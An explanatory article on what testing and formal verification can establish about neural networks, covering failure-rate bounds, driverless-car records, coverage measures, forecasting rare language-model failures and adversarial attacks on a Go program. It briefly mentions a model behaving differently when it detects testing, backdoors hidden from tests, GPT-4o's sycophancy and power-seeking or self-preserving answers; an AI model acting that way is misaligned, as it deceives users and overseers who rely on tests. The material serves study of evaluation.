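# Testing and static analysis of neural networks: what each can establish about behaviour

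## Two ways of examining a trained network

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, which are set by training. Testing and static analysis are two families of methods for finding out how the trained network behaves. A tester runs the network on chosen inputs and looks at the outputs. An analyst uses the numbers inside the network to derive statements about inputs that nobody has run. Both practices come from software engineering, and they matter more now that engineers use networks in cars, avionics and medical diagnosis. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026), the report on an annual contest between verification programs, states that such systems still "largely lack formal guarantees".

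### What a network computes

The simplest kind, a feedforward network, passes numbers through a series of layers in one direction. Each unit in a layer multiplies every incoming number by a weight, adds up the results and a constant (the bias), and applies a fixed rule to the total. A common rule is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which turns a negative total into 0 and leaves a positive total unchanged: ReLU(z) = max(z, 0). *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) notes that most verification methods assume networks of this type. With ReLUs, the network's output is a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant as long as no unit's output switches between zero and positive, so the function consists of flat pieces that meet at creases.

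In the lecture notes *Verification of Neural Networks*, Bollig (2026) compares two tiny networks, each with two inputs, three ReLU units and one output. The first uses only the weights 0, 1 and −1. It computes ReLU(x1 − x2) + ReLU(x2) − ReLU(−x2), which simplifies to the larger of the two inputs. The second has weights such as 0.33, 1.13 and −1.03, and Bollig remarks that its function is less clear. It outputs 3.049 for the inputs 3 and 2, 9.026 for 4 and 9, and 92.79 for 4 and 93.

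In those three runs, the second network also returned the larger input, with a small error. Examining its weights shows that it is wrong for every pair of negative inputs, which no number of further tests on positive pairs would have revealed. The three units never output less than 0, and the final layer multiplies their outputs by positive weights and adds 0.07, so the network cannot output anything below 0.07. For −3 and −2, it returns exactly 0.07 instead of −2.

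Practical networks get their weights from training. A developer chooses the number and size of the layers, a collection of examples with correct answers, and a measure of error. A program then repeatedly adjusts the weights in small steps to reduce the error on the examples. The result is an algorithm, a fixed sequence of arithmetic operations, but nobody decided what each unit should stand for, and no design document explains why one weight is 1.13. A network that succeeds on the examples may still behave incorrectly on other inputs, and *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) gives this as the reason for verifying networks.

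### Testing and static analysis in ordinary software

Dynamic testing means running a network on particular inputs and judging the outputs. The classic statement of its limits comes from Edsger Dijkstra's *Notes on Structured Programming* (1970), which says of ordinary machines and programs that testing can be used "to show the presence of bugs, but never to show their ...". Dijkstra's example was a circuit at his university that multiplied two 27-bit whole numbers. Testing all 2^54 multiplications, at some tens of microseconds each, would have taken more than 10,000 years. Any feasible test covers a negligible fraction of the cases and may miss whole classes of critical ones.

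The remark is too strong if taken literally. Testing every possible input does establish the absence of errors, and a partial test establishes it for the inputs tested, as the essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out. But neural networks usually have too many possible inputs to test them all. For a network that takes greyscale images of 28 by 28 pixels with 256 shades, the number of possible inputs has 1,889 digits.

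Dijkstra concluded that engineers must reason from a mechanism's structure instead of treating it as a black box. Two years later, in *The Humble Programmer* (1972), he advised programmers to let the program and the proof of its correctness "grow hand in hand". Ordinary training produces no proof alongside the weights, and the analyst has to work with whatever structure the weights have.

Static analysis means deriving statements about a network's behaviour from its weights and structure, without relying on sample runs. Michael Ernst's *Static and dynamic analysis* (2003) describes the two approaches as complementary for ordinary programs. A static analyser tracks many possible executions at once by using a simplified model of the program's state. Its results hold for all future runs, but they may be weak. For a function that returns the absolute value of a number, a cautious analyser might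 report only that the result is never negative. Dynamic analysis is exact about the runs it covers and usually takes little computation. However, its results may not carry over to other runs, and it can be hard to tell a true property of the program from an accident of the chosen tests, such as the apparent rule in Bollig's three runs.

Ernst also thought the two approaches were more alike than their practitioners supposed, since both directly consider only a subset of the possible executions. Generalising from that subset makes dynamic analysis unreliable and static analysis imprecise. He urged researchers to build hybrids, and some tools for verifying networks now combine the two approaches. ACT, an entrant in the 2026 contest, runs sample inputs and checks that the results fall within the limits its static analysis has computed. A result outside those limits shows that the verifier has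 a fault.

### Specifications, counterexamples and verifiers

Formal verification, the strictest form of static analysis, proves mathematically that a stated property holds for every input in a stated set. The specification is the exact statement to be checked. It consists of a set of allowed inputs (the input region) and a condition on the outputs. *When to Trust AI* (Kwiatkowska and Zhang, 2023) calls these the precondition and the postcondition. In its notation, a network is a function f, and the specification is that f(x) satisfies the postcondition for every x that satisfies the precondition.

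A counterexample is an input inside the region whose output breaks the condition. According to *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026), verifiers in practice search for a counterexample, and the property counts as proved once they have shown that none exists. When tools in the annual contest disagree, Ladner and colleagues place the burden of proof on the tool that reports a violation, because the organisers can run the network on the submitted input and look at the output. There is no equally simple way to check a claim that no counterexample exists.

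A verifier is sound if it never declares a false property proved. It is complete if, given enough time, it proves or disproves every property. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that always answered "unknown" would be sound. Useful incomplete verifiers do much better, but they can still fail to prove a true property when their estimates of the network's values are too loose. *FAME* (2026) describes the result as a "don't know" state.

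*Propose, Solve, Verify* (2025), a paper on computer-generated programs, treats a test suite as a verifier that accepts any program that passes all the tests. Such a verifier is unsound, because a wrong program can pass. The paper describes formal proof as sound, but only with respect to the specification. Even a flawless proof doesn't cover anything important that the specification omits.

### What changes when the program is a network

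An ordinary program has names, comments and separate routines for separate cases that show what its programmers intended, but a trained network has none of these. In *(Hyper)Safety Certification of Neural Network Surrogates for Aircraft Braking Distance Estimation*, Caterina Urban prints a toy network as program text. The network uses six inputs, including the aircraft's weight, its speed and the wind, to choose between landing and going around. The text is 14 lines of arithmetic with constants such as 0.120875 and −2.103565. A reader could work out any output by hand but could not point to the line that deals with a tailwind. Networks in practical use can have millions of weights, and outsiders often cannot see them. They have only black-box access, which lets them query a model, and lack white-box access, which also lets them inspect its weights and internal values.

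Testers of ordinary software often measure progress by coverage, the share of a program's lines or branches that the tests have run. In Urban's text, a single input runs every line. The only branches are in the 12 ReLU units, each of which outputs either 0 or its own total, so there are at most 2^12 = 4,096 combinations. A tester could count how many have occurred. But nobody designed any combination to handle a particular situation, such as a wet runway or strong winds, so a high count is weak evidence that the tests have covered the situations that matter.

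The third difference is the specification. Proving an animal classifier correct would require a mathematical definition of when a picture shows a dog, and Bollig observes that anyone who could write one would probably not need a network. Developers supply labelled examples instead. The lack of a specification hampers testers as well as analysts, because a new picture has no label to check the network's output against until a person provides one.

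Verification therefore concentrates on partial properties that can be stated exactly. The most studied is local robustness, which means that a classifier's output stays the same for all small changes to one input. Bollig's list also includes fairness, such as an unchanged loan decision when only the applicant's gender differs, and equivalence, where a small network must assign the same classes as a larger one over a set of inputs. Each property covers only part of good behaviour. For example, a classifier that labelled every picture "dog" would be locally robust at every input but wrong about every picture of anything else. Broader notions of safety are even harder to state exactly.

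### An example network

A network with two inputs and two hidden units is small enough to follow by hand. The inputs x1 and x2 can each take any value from −1 to 1, and the network computes

h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2)

h2 = ReLU(x1 − x2)

y = h1 + h2

All the weights are 1 except the −1 in front of x2 in the second line, and all the biases are 0. For the inputs 0.5 and 0.25, h1 is 0.75, h2 is 0.25 and y is 1. For −0.5 and 0.75, h1 is 0.25. The total in the second unit is −1.25, so h2 is 0 and y is 0.25. The first layer and input range are the same as in Kwiatkowska and Zhang's worked example, but their network has a second hidden layer.

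The true maximum of y is 2, but a tester or verifier does not know this at the start. Either would typically check whether y is always at most 2.5. The specification for this check has an input region, the square of all pairs (x1, x2) between −1 and 1, and an output condition, y ≤ 2.5. A counterexample would be a pair in the square for which y exceeds 2.5. The important question is how much of the answer a method can establish from runs alone or from the weights alone.

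### Four kinds of claim

Evidence about a network can support claims of very different strength. In all of these claims, a failure is an output that violates the specification or, for a system in use, departs from the behaviour people need.

| Claim | In the example network | What would support it |
|---|---|---|
| A failure exists | Some pair in the square gives y above 2.5 | One such pair |
| Failures are rare on a given distribution | With all pairs in the square equally likely, y exceeds 2.5 less than once in 1,000 inputs | A large enough random sample, or a calculation from the weights |
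| No failure exists in a region | Every pair in the square gives y of at most 2.5 | A proof, or a run of every possible input |
| The system is safe in use | No equivalent until y controls something | Evidence about the network, its specification and its surroundings together |

*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes falsification, the search for conditions that make a system fail, from estimating the probability of failure. The textbook *Algorithms for Validation* (Kochenderfer, Katz and colleagues) covers both and adds formal methods for reachability, which concern the states a system can enter.

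A single failure refutes the claim that a region of inputs contains none, but it reveals little about how often failures happen. That frequency depends on the input distribution, meaning the probabilities with which inputs occur in a test or in use. A road-sign classifier might fail on one in a million ordinary photographs but on most photographs that an attacker has altered. If a proof shows that a region contains no failures, the failure rate within that region is zero whatever the distribution, but the proof does not cover inputs outside it.

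The two halves of the table do not correspond to testing and static analysis. Verifiers also find failures, and Kwiatkowska and Zhang mention a branch of verification that computes the proportion of inputs that satisfy a condition.

Proving that a network meets a specification does not prove that it is safe to use. Pezzè and Young (2008), in *Software Testing and Analysis*, distinguish verification, which checks two descriptions against each other, from validation, which compares a description with people's actual needs. Suppose an analyst proved that a runway-warning network never advises landing when a braking formula gives too long a stopping distance. The proof would not show that the formula holds on ice, that the wind sensor works or that pilots heed the warning. It might not even apply to the software on board, because the network in the proof is a mathematical object and the deployed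 version can behave differently. *No Soundness in the Real World* describes a case in which one deployment of such a network misclassifies inputs.

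## Random tests and operating records

The most direct way to estimate a network's failure rate is to draw inputs at random, run the network on each one and count the failures. Testers need only black-box access. The same statistics apply to networks of any size and to operating records, where the inputs come from ordinary use.

### What a run of clean tests establishes

Suppose a network fails with probability p on an input drawn from some distribution. It passes n independent tests with probability (1 − p)^n. If p is 1%, the network has a 37% chance of passing 100 tests but about 1 chance in 23,000 of passing 1,000.

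After n clean tests, a tester can therefore rule out high values of the failure rate p. By convention, testers usually reject every value that would have given the clean run a probability below 5%. The largest remaining value satisfies (1 − p)^n = 0.05, or n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05. Since ln 0.05 is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is close to −p for small p, this value is about 3/n. With 1,000 clean tests, the tester can state with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most 0.3%. For 99% confidence, the bound is about 4.6/n.

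The 95% confidence level describes the testing procedure. If 100 networks each had a failure rate of 0.3% and a developer ran 1,000 tests on each, about five networks would pass every test. The probability that a particular network meets the bound is a different figure, because it also depends on what the tester had reason to believe before testing.

Doubling the number of tests without a failure only halves the upper bound on the failure rate. To show that a system fails less than once in a billion hours, engineers would need to run it for about 3 billion hours, or 342,000 years, without a failure.

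### A false claim that usually passes

The maximum value of y in the example network is 2, so the claim that y is at most 1.99 is false by a margin of 0.01. Wherever x1 is larger than the absolute value of x2, both hidden units are active and y equals 2 × x1, so y exceeds 1.99 when x1 is greater than 0.995. The inputs that violate the claim fill a strip along the right-hand edge of the input square, 0.005 wide and 2 high, plus two slivers near the corners. Together they cover about 0.25% of the square's area.

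If a tester draws 100 pairs uniformly from the square, the probability that all of them satisfy the false claim is 0.9975^100, or about 78%. With 1,000 pairs the probability falls to 8%, and the tester needs about 1,200 for a 95% chance of hitting the strip. After 100 tests without a failure, the 3/n rule gives a failure rate of at most 3%. This is correct, since the true rate is 0.25%, but it doesn't establish that y never exceeds 1.99.

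The true claim that y is at most 2.5 passes the same 100 tests and has the same 3% bound, so a list of passes doesn't distinguish the two claims. The values of y are more informative, because the largest of the 100 would typically be about 1.97, which is very close to the other claim's limit and well below 2.5.

### Conditions for the bound

The derivation assumes that the test inputs are drawn independently. A thousand consecutive frames from a car's camera, all showing the same street in the same light, amount to far fewer than a thousand independent tests.

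Inference from random tests also assumes that the network stays the same. Once a developer retrains it, the earlier tests describe a different function. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that repairing an ordinary program can introduce a new fault, and that there is no limit to how much worse it may be. They saw no way to gain confidence in a repair except to run the repaired program for a long time without failures.

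For the calculated bound to hold, a person or program must also recognise every failure. If half the failures are missed, the true bound is twice as high.

The assumption most likely to fail is that inputs in use come from the same distribution as inputs in the tests. Suppose the tester of the example network draws pairs from the whole square, but in use x1 always lies between 0.9 and 1. About 5% of the inputs in use then fall in the strip of failures, which exceeds the 3% bound. With the same weights, every input fails if x1 is always exactly 1, and none fails if x1 is always negative.

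Testing still gives a weaker guarantee when the distribution of inputs changes by a limited amount. If no input is more than k times as likely in use as in testing, the failure rate in use is at most k times the rate in testing. Restricting x1 to values between 0.9 and 1 makes those inputs 20 times as likely, and the failure rate rises by the same factor, from 0.25% to 5%. Developers seldom know k, and no finite k exists if some inputs that occur in use could never have occurred in the tests. If a model detects that it is being tested and behaves differently as a result, its failure rate in testing no longer limits its failure rate in use.

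### Failure rates of one in a billion

In the early 1990s, the most frequently quoted requirement for civil airliners was fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini did not think this excessive, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would still have about a 10% chance of at least one catastrophic failure of a given system, and each aircraft has many such systems. The requirement excluded software faults, and they considered this exemption unreasonable.

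In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, the NASA engineers Butler and Finelli (1993) worked out how much testing it would take to demonstrate such reliability. They considered a system with a one-in-a-billion probability of failing during a ten-hour flight, which gives an average time to failure of 10 billion hours. Testers running one copy would wait 1.14 million years, on average, to see a failure. With 10,000 copies they would wait 114 years, and Butler and Finelli thought budgets rarely allowed more than ten. Copies of a neural network cost much less than copies of a flight computer, but a network running in a simulator gets simulated inputs, which may differ from those it will meet in the air.

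Running tests faster than normal operation shortens testing for some systems. A system that receives one input a day, but can be tested at ten inputs a second, would need only about 1.3 years of testing to reach the same standard. Flight control software already receives ten inputs a second or more in normal operation, so faster testing would save little time. Butler and Finelli add that checking whether each answer is correct often takes longer than producing it.

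Developers usually repair faults as they find them, and Butler and Finelli extrapolated from the resulting improvement, using data from an earlier experiment on six programs. In one program, the probability of failure per input fell from 98% after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would reach the required level after 23 repairs, but finding the last of the 23 faults would take 340,000 years. For the other five programs, the estimates ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

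Testing reveals the most frequent faults first. The remaining faults are harder to find, and removing each one brings a smaller improvement. Littlewood and Strigini observed this effect in a command and control system. After 40 failures, the total testing time was 22 times the average time to the next failure. After 130 failures, the ratio was 70.

For an observer who starts with no information about the failure rate, the probability that a system will survive another t hours after t0 hours without failure is t0/(t0 + t). A system that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has an even chance of running for another 1,000, and a one in ten chance of running for another 9,000. The observer would have to see a billion hours without failure before giving even odds of a billion more. Strong prior beliefs can replace some of the testing, but then the conclusion depends mainly on those beliefs.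 A good record with earlier products doesn't justify beliefs that strong. If a development method has succeeded in ten projects out of ten, the same reasoning gives a probability of 11/12 that the next one will succeed, which is far too low for an airliner.

Such systems can be reliable. Littlewood and Strigini mention American telephone switches that met a requirement of no more than three minutes' downtime a year. But it is hard to know how reliable a system is before it has been in use for a very long time.

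### How many miles a driverless car needs

Cars are a more favourable case, because human drivers fail much more often than airliners do. In the United States in 2013, road crashes caused 1.09 deaths and 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles driven. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in the RAND Corporation report *Driving to Safety*, used these rates to calculate how far driverless cars would have to travel to support three claims.

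| Claim, with 95% confidence | Miles needed for deaths | Miles needed for reported injuries |
|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than the human rate, after a record without a single failure | 275 million | 3.9 million |
| The measured rate is within 20% of the true rate, if that equals the human rate | 8.8 billion | 125 million |
| The rate is lower than the human rate, if it is in fact 20% lower | 11 billion | 161 million |

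The figure of 275 million miles also comes from the 3/n rule, as 3 divided by 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would cover that distance in 12.5 years. The second row requires far more driving because the fleet must have about 96 fatal failures before the estimate is precise enough. The distances in the third row are also long enough that a fleet that really is 20% better would have an 80% chance of showing it. For deaths, the same 100 cars would have to drive for about 500 years.

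Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not establish the cars' safety before release by test-driving alone. They suggested adding simulation, tests of particular scenarios and limited pilot services, but expected some uncertainty to remain even then. By their calculation, developers could establish a fleet's safety after release, if the public accepted the risk in the meantime.

### The record of a driverless fleet

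Waymo, an American driverless taxi company, now has a record on this scale. In September 2026 it published figures for 271.3 million miles without a human driver, covering all its driving in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta up to the end of June. It compared its cars with human-driven passenger vehicles in the same areas. Waymo took the human crash rates from police reports, left out freeways, and gave more weight to the districts where its own cars drive most.

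| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| An airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |

The last row corresponds to about 3 crashes where human drivers would have had about 58. Differences this large are much easier to establish than the 20% improvement in Kalra and Paddock's example, and chance does not plausibly explain them.

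Waymo reports no separate result for deaths because its fleet has not driven enough miles. The fleet's mileage is almost the 275 million in the first row of Kalra and Paddock's table, but that figure applies only to a record without deaths. *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* (Tucson.com, 2026) reports that in September 2025 a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car, fell into the road and died after another car hit them. The calculation counts deaths regardless of fault, and one death raises the required distance to about 435 million miles.

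The comparison is also limited to surface streets in cities with little snow, and it does not adjust for the time of day. The human benchmark includes drunk and tired drivers, so the result does not show how the cars compare with an attentive, sober driver. The injury figures depend partly on Waymo's assumption that 32% of human injury crashes are never reported to police. The record also combines many versions of the software, so the average would not reveal a recent version that was worse. Waymo says it uses other methods to decide whether a new version is safe enough, then checks those decisions against the crash statistics.

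An outside study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by insurers, used a different method and found a smaller but still large advantage, described in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Its researchers read the crash reports that companies filed from 2021 to 2024 and kept only crashes that an ordinary driver would have reported to the police. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo's cars had 64 such crashes, a rate 68% lower than that of human drivers in the same places. The rate was 76% lower in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco and 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. The institute could not calculate rates for other companies because only Waymo publishes its mileage.

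Unlike any analysis of a network's weights, an operating record covers the sensors, the brakes, the remote staff who advise the cars and the behaviour of other road users, all of which affect whether people get hurt. Because it records only the combined result, it gives little information about how much each part of the system contributes to safety, or about what would happen if one part changed.

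### Failures found after release

In May 2026 Waymo paused its freeway service in Phoenix and other cities to fix its operations around construction sites. Tucson.com notes that federal data listed no Waymo incidents at freeway construction sites in Phoenix, so the company acted without waiting for crashes there. The millions of miles in Waymo's published comparison exclude freeways, so they could not have revealed the problem.

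In 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main language model behind ChatGPT, because the updated model was sycophantic, flattering users and agreeing with them too readily. Testing it on more random conversations would not have exposed this fault unless the people or programs judging them had counted flattery as a failure.

Tests miss other failures because they are rare. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on large software systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. A developer with a handful of test machines would almost certainly never see a particular fault of this kind, but if 5,000 customers run the software continuously, one of them will encounter it about once a year.

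The gap between the number of queries tested and the number received in use is even larger for language models. Test sets usually contain hundreds or thousands of queries, while widely used models receive billions a day. A developer who checks 1,000 answers and sees no harmful ones can bound the failure rate at 0.3%, which still allows up to 3 million failures in a billion answers.

### Forecasting rare behaviour from small tests

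Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to predict failures in large deployments from tests that contain none. They relied on language models choosing their words partly at random, so that the same request for a dangerous recipe may produce a refusal on most runs and usable instructions on a few. They call the chance of the unwanted answer the query's elicitation probability. A query that produced a refusal may have an elicitation probability of one in a thousand or one in a billion, and a tester who records only passes and failures cannot tell which. The tester of the example network loses similar information by recording that y was below 1.99 but not by how much.

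The forecast uses extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability p into a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises with p. For a broad class of distributions, the share of queries above a high score shrinks exponentially as the score increases, so a plot of the logarithm of that share against the score is close to a straight line at the upper end. The researchers fit a line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to the score that only one query in 10,000 or 100,000 should exceed.

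Suppose that one test query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10^−6, and one in 1,000 has at least 10^−4. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If the straight-line trend continues, it shrinks by another third with each tenfold increase in the number of queries. The worst of 10,000 queries should then have a probability of about 10^−2.7, or 0.2%, and the worst of 100,000 about 1.7%. An attacker who could repeat that last query would expect to succeed within about 60 attempts.

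In the main experiment, the researchers generated 100,000 requests for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They tested two of Anthropic's Claude models, each before and after safety training. To save computing time, they mostly measured the probability of one harmful sentence, which they could calculate from the model's word probabilities without generating answers. They then used 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the highest probability of harmful output among 10,000 to 90,000 others.

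The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, rising to 86% when the researchers used 900 queries to forecast the result for 90,000. The average error across the experiment was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have missed by much more. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the highest ones, had an average error of about 250. It also underestimated the danger in 72% of cases, compared with 34% for the extreme-value method. Underestimates matter more than overestimates because they could lead a developer to release an unsafe model.

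In a smaller experiment that was closer to real misuse, the researchers sampled 100 or 500 complete answers to each query and searched them for a keyword that indicated useful instructions. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether at least one query would succeed more than half the time. In another experiment, the researchers varied the standing instructions that developers give a model and measured how often the model chose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions. The forecasts were more accurate there, with an average error of 5 percentage points, but a model's multiple-choice answers may not match what it does when it can act freely.

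The method gives a developer an estimate, where the 3/n rule gives only an upper bound, but it requires stronger assumptions. Jones and colleagues assume that test queries and real queries come from the same distribution, and they did not study attackers who adapt their queries to the model's answers. The line is fitted to only ten scores, so a different random test set can change its slope considerably. The largest deployments they simulated had 1,000 times as many queries as the test, whereas going from 1,000 test queries to a billion real ones means extrapolating by a factor of a million.

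Relying on the straight line also means assuming that the worst queries in use are more extreme versions of the worst queries in the test. This may not be true of a model with a backdoor, which is behaviour built into the model that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. If no test query contains the trigger, the ten highest scores give no sign of the backdoor.

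## Deliberate searches for failures

Random testing of the example network takes about 1,200 inputs to have a 95% chance of showing that y can exceed 1.99. A search that uses each result to choose the next input can find the same failure in fewer than 30 runs. Testers and attackers use such searches because they reach failures too rare to turn up by chance.

### Climbing the gradient

During training, a program calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the error. A search for failures keeps the weights fixed and calculates how a small change in each input would affect the output. These rates of change form the gradient, which gives the direction in which the output rises fastest. The most common method is projected gradient descent, which, despite its name, climbs when the tester wants a larger value:

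1. Pick a random starting input in the allowed region.
2. Run the network and calculate the gradient.
3. Move the input a small step in the direction of the gradient.
4. If the step has left the region, move the input back to the nearest point inside (the projection).
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until an input violates the specification or the steps run out, then restart from another random input.

For an image classifier, the search usually maximises the loss, the measure of error used in training. In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) maximise L(h(x + δ), c), where h is the network, x the original image, c its correct label and δ the change to the image. No pixel may change by more than a limit ε. If the search succeeds, x + δ is an adversarial example, a slightly altered input that the network gets wrong. Kwiatkowska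 and Zhang show a dashboard photograph in which turning one pixel green makes a network classify a red traffic light as green.

In the example network, the diagonals divide the input square into four quarters, each with its own gradient.

| Quarter | Active units | y | Direction of the gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Both | 2 × x1 | Right |
| Top | h1 only | x1 + x2 | Up and right |
| Bottom | h2 only | x1 − x2 | Down and right |
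| Left | Neither | 0 | None, because the gradient is zero |

Suppose each step is a quarter of the gradient and the search starts at (−0.5, 0.75), where y is 0.25. The first step leads to (−0.25, 1), where y is 0.75. The second would lead to (0, 1.25), which is outside the square, so the projection moves the input to (0, 1). Four more steps along the top edge reach (1, 1), where y is 2.

The search reaches y = 2 within eight steps from any start in the right, top or bottom quarter, but it never moves from a start in the left quarter. With three random starts, it has a 98% chance of reaching the maximum, because it fails only if all three are in the left quarter. But if a tester always started near x1 = −1, the search would return a maximum of 0, and the false claim that y never exceeds 0.5 would appear to hold.

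### Searching for untested parts of a network

Gradient search tends to find whichever failure the gradient leads to from its starting point. Software engineers also wanted a way to explore the whole network and to know when they had tested enough. In *DeepXplore*, Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017) proposed neuron coverage, the share of a network's units whose output exceeds a chosen threshold for at least one test input. They meant it to replace code coverage, because in most of the systems they tested, one random input ran all of the code but activated less than 10% of the units.

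DeepXplore takes several networks trained for the same task and an unlabelled input on which they agree. It then uses gradients to change the input, aiming both to make the networks disagree and to activate units that earlier tests left inactive. If one network steers left and the others steer right, at least one is probably wrong, so nobody has to label the new image. The method misses any error that all the networks share.

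Pei and colleagues applied DeepXplore to 15 networks with 132,057 units in total. On a laptop, it found an average of one error-producing input per second. One steering network correctly steered left for one image but steered right, into a guardrail, for a slightly darker version.

These failures were real, but they do not show that coverage measures how good a set of tests is. In the example network, the single input (0.5, 0.25) activates both hidden units and gives 100% neuron coverage. Adding one test from each of the other quarters covers every combination of active units, yet the largest y among the four tests could still be only 1. Huang notes in *Testing Deep Neural Networks* that full neuron coverage is too easy to reach, while working through every combination would amount to formal verification and could involve more than 2^10,000 cases.

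Harel-Canada and colleagues tested whether higher coverage exposes more failures by adding a term that rewarded coverage to two gradient attacks. They generated 2,095 test suites for eight networks, the largest with 563,210 units. Coverage had a strong positive correlation with the attack success rate in only 2 of 64 comparisons, and a negative correlation in 33. Higher coverage also tended to make the images less natural.

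### Newer coverage measures

Later measures record more than whether a unit is active. In *Antidote or Placebo?*, Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) tested seven of them on language models that are small by current standards, including BERT, T5 and Llama-2. They started with 5,000 texts that a model classified correctly, then added either 5,000 altered texts that it misclassified or 5,000 similarly altered texts that it still classified correctly. A measure that is useful for finding faults should rise much more when the misclassified texts are added.

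Across all the measures and model types, adding errors to the tests raised the scores by only about 0.3 percentage points more than harmless changes did. One measure, which counts unusually high or low unit outputs, rose from 45% to 67.5% when the researchers added errors to the tests for Llama-2. But for models of Llama-2's type, the average increase was 22.1 points with errors and 21.6 with harmless changes. The measures were better at detecting whether a test set was varied, and using them to guide the search increased the number of failures by less than 5%.

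*Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2026) reports a more basic fault in a leading measure based on how widely the units' outputs vary. If two tests give a unit the values 10 and −10, the variance is 100. Adding tests with the values 5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5, even though the larger set includes every test in the smaller one. The measure's designers ignored tests that lower the score to avoid this, but the score then depends on the order of the tests. Shuffling the same images changed it by up to 10.42%.

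The best evidence for such measures comes from Abbasishahkoo, Dadkhah and colleagues (2023), in *TEASMA*. For seven image classifiers, they tried to predict the share of a network's known faults that a test set would reveal. The most accurate predictor was the mutation score. To calculate it, a tester makes many slightly damaged copies of the network and counts how many give a wrong answer on at least one test that the original gets right. Two coverage measures that compare test inputs with the training data also worked well. The R² between predicted and actual results was at least 0.94 for the mutation score and at least 0.90 for the two coverage measures.

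However, the researchers first had to fit a separate curve for each network, using its training data. The relationship between score and faults varied so much between networks that a raw score, such as 80%, had no fixed meaning. The predictions also concern inputs like those in the training data, so they do not show how a network would perform on inputs chosen by an attacker.

### A reliable way to beat a superhuman Go program

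An attacker can also be a trained network. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained one to beat KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations, and its strength depends on how many positions it examines before each move. With 4,096 of these examined positions, called visits, it is much stronger than the best human players.

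The attacker could run KataGo's network on any position but had no access to its weights. The attacker started with random weights and trained by playing against a fixed copy of KataGo, learning only from its own moves. When looking ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. Because an untrained attacker would lose every game against the full program, the researchers began with early, weak versions of KataGo and moved to stronger ones as the attacker improved.

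The first attacker got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead under the computer rules. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search. Training it took 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The researchers then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing early, and the attacker lost all 1,000 games.

They trained another attacker against the patched program, and it got KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. It won 97.3% of 1,000 games against the original KataGo at 4,096 visits. At 10 million visits, which can take more than an hour per move, it still won 72% of 50 games. For most of a typical game, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 99%, often until one move before the capture.

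The attacker was a poor Go player that amateurs could beat, but it defeated KataGo by steering games into positions that KataGo misjudged. KataGo had learned by playing against itself, and an opponent that misjudged the same positions was unlikely to steer towards them. The games behind KataGo's excellent average results therefore hardly ever included such positions. The attacker changed which positions arose, so a very rare failure became almost certain.

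Years of use had not revealed the weakness either. Professionals and enthusiasts had played against KataGo since 2019, and Wang and colleagues knew of no earlier use of the trick. One of the researchers, a strong player, learned the trick from the attacker's games and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, without help from a computer.

Average strength can also be a poor guide to which of two programs is easier to exploit. *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks* (2026) reports experiments with a digital card game in which closely matched programs were 28 percentage points apart when they faced an opponent trained to beat them.

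### Defences against the Go attack

KataGo's developer responded by starting a small share of its training games from positions based on the attack. The original attacker soon stopped winning. For *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues then trained the attacker further against a defended version of KataGo, and the attacker's win rate rose from 0% to 92%. The extra training took 8% of the computing power used for the defence.

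They also built two defences of their own. In one, they alternated for nine rounds between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it. In the other, they replaced KataGo's type of network with a vision transformer, which processes the board differently. All three defended programs remained vulnerable to new versions of the ring attack, even at 65,536 visits.

| Defence | Games won by an attacker trained against it |
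|---|---|
| Training on positions from the attack | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 78% |

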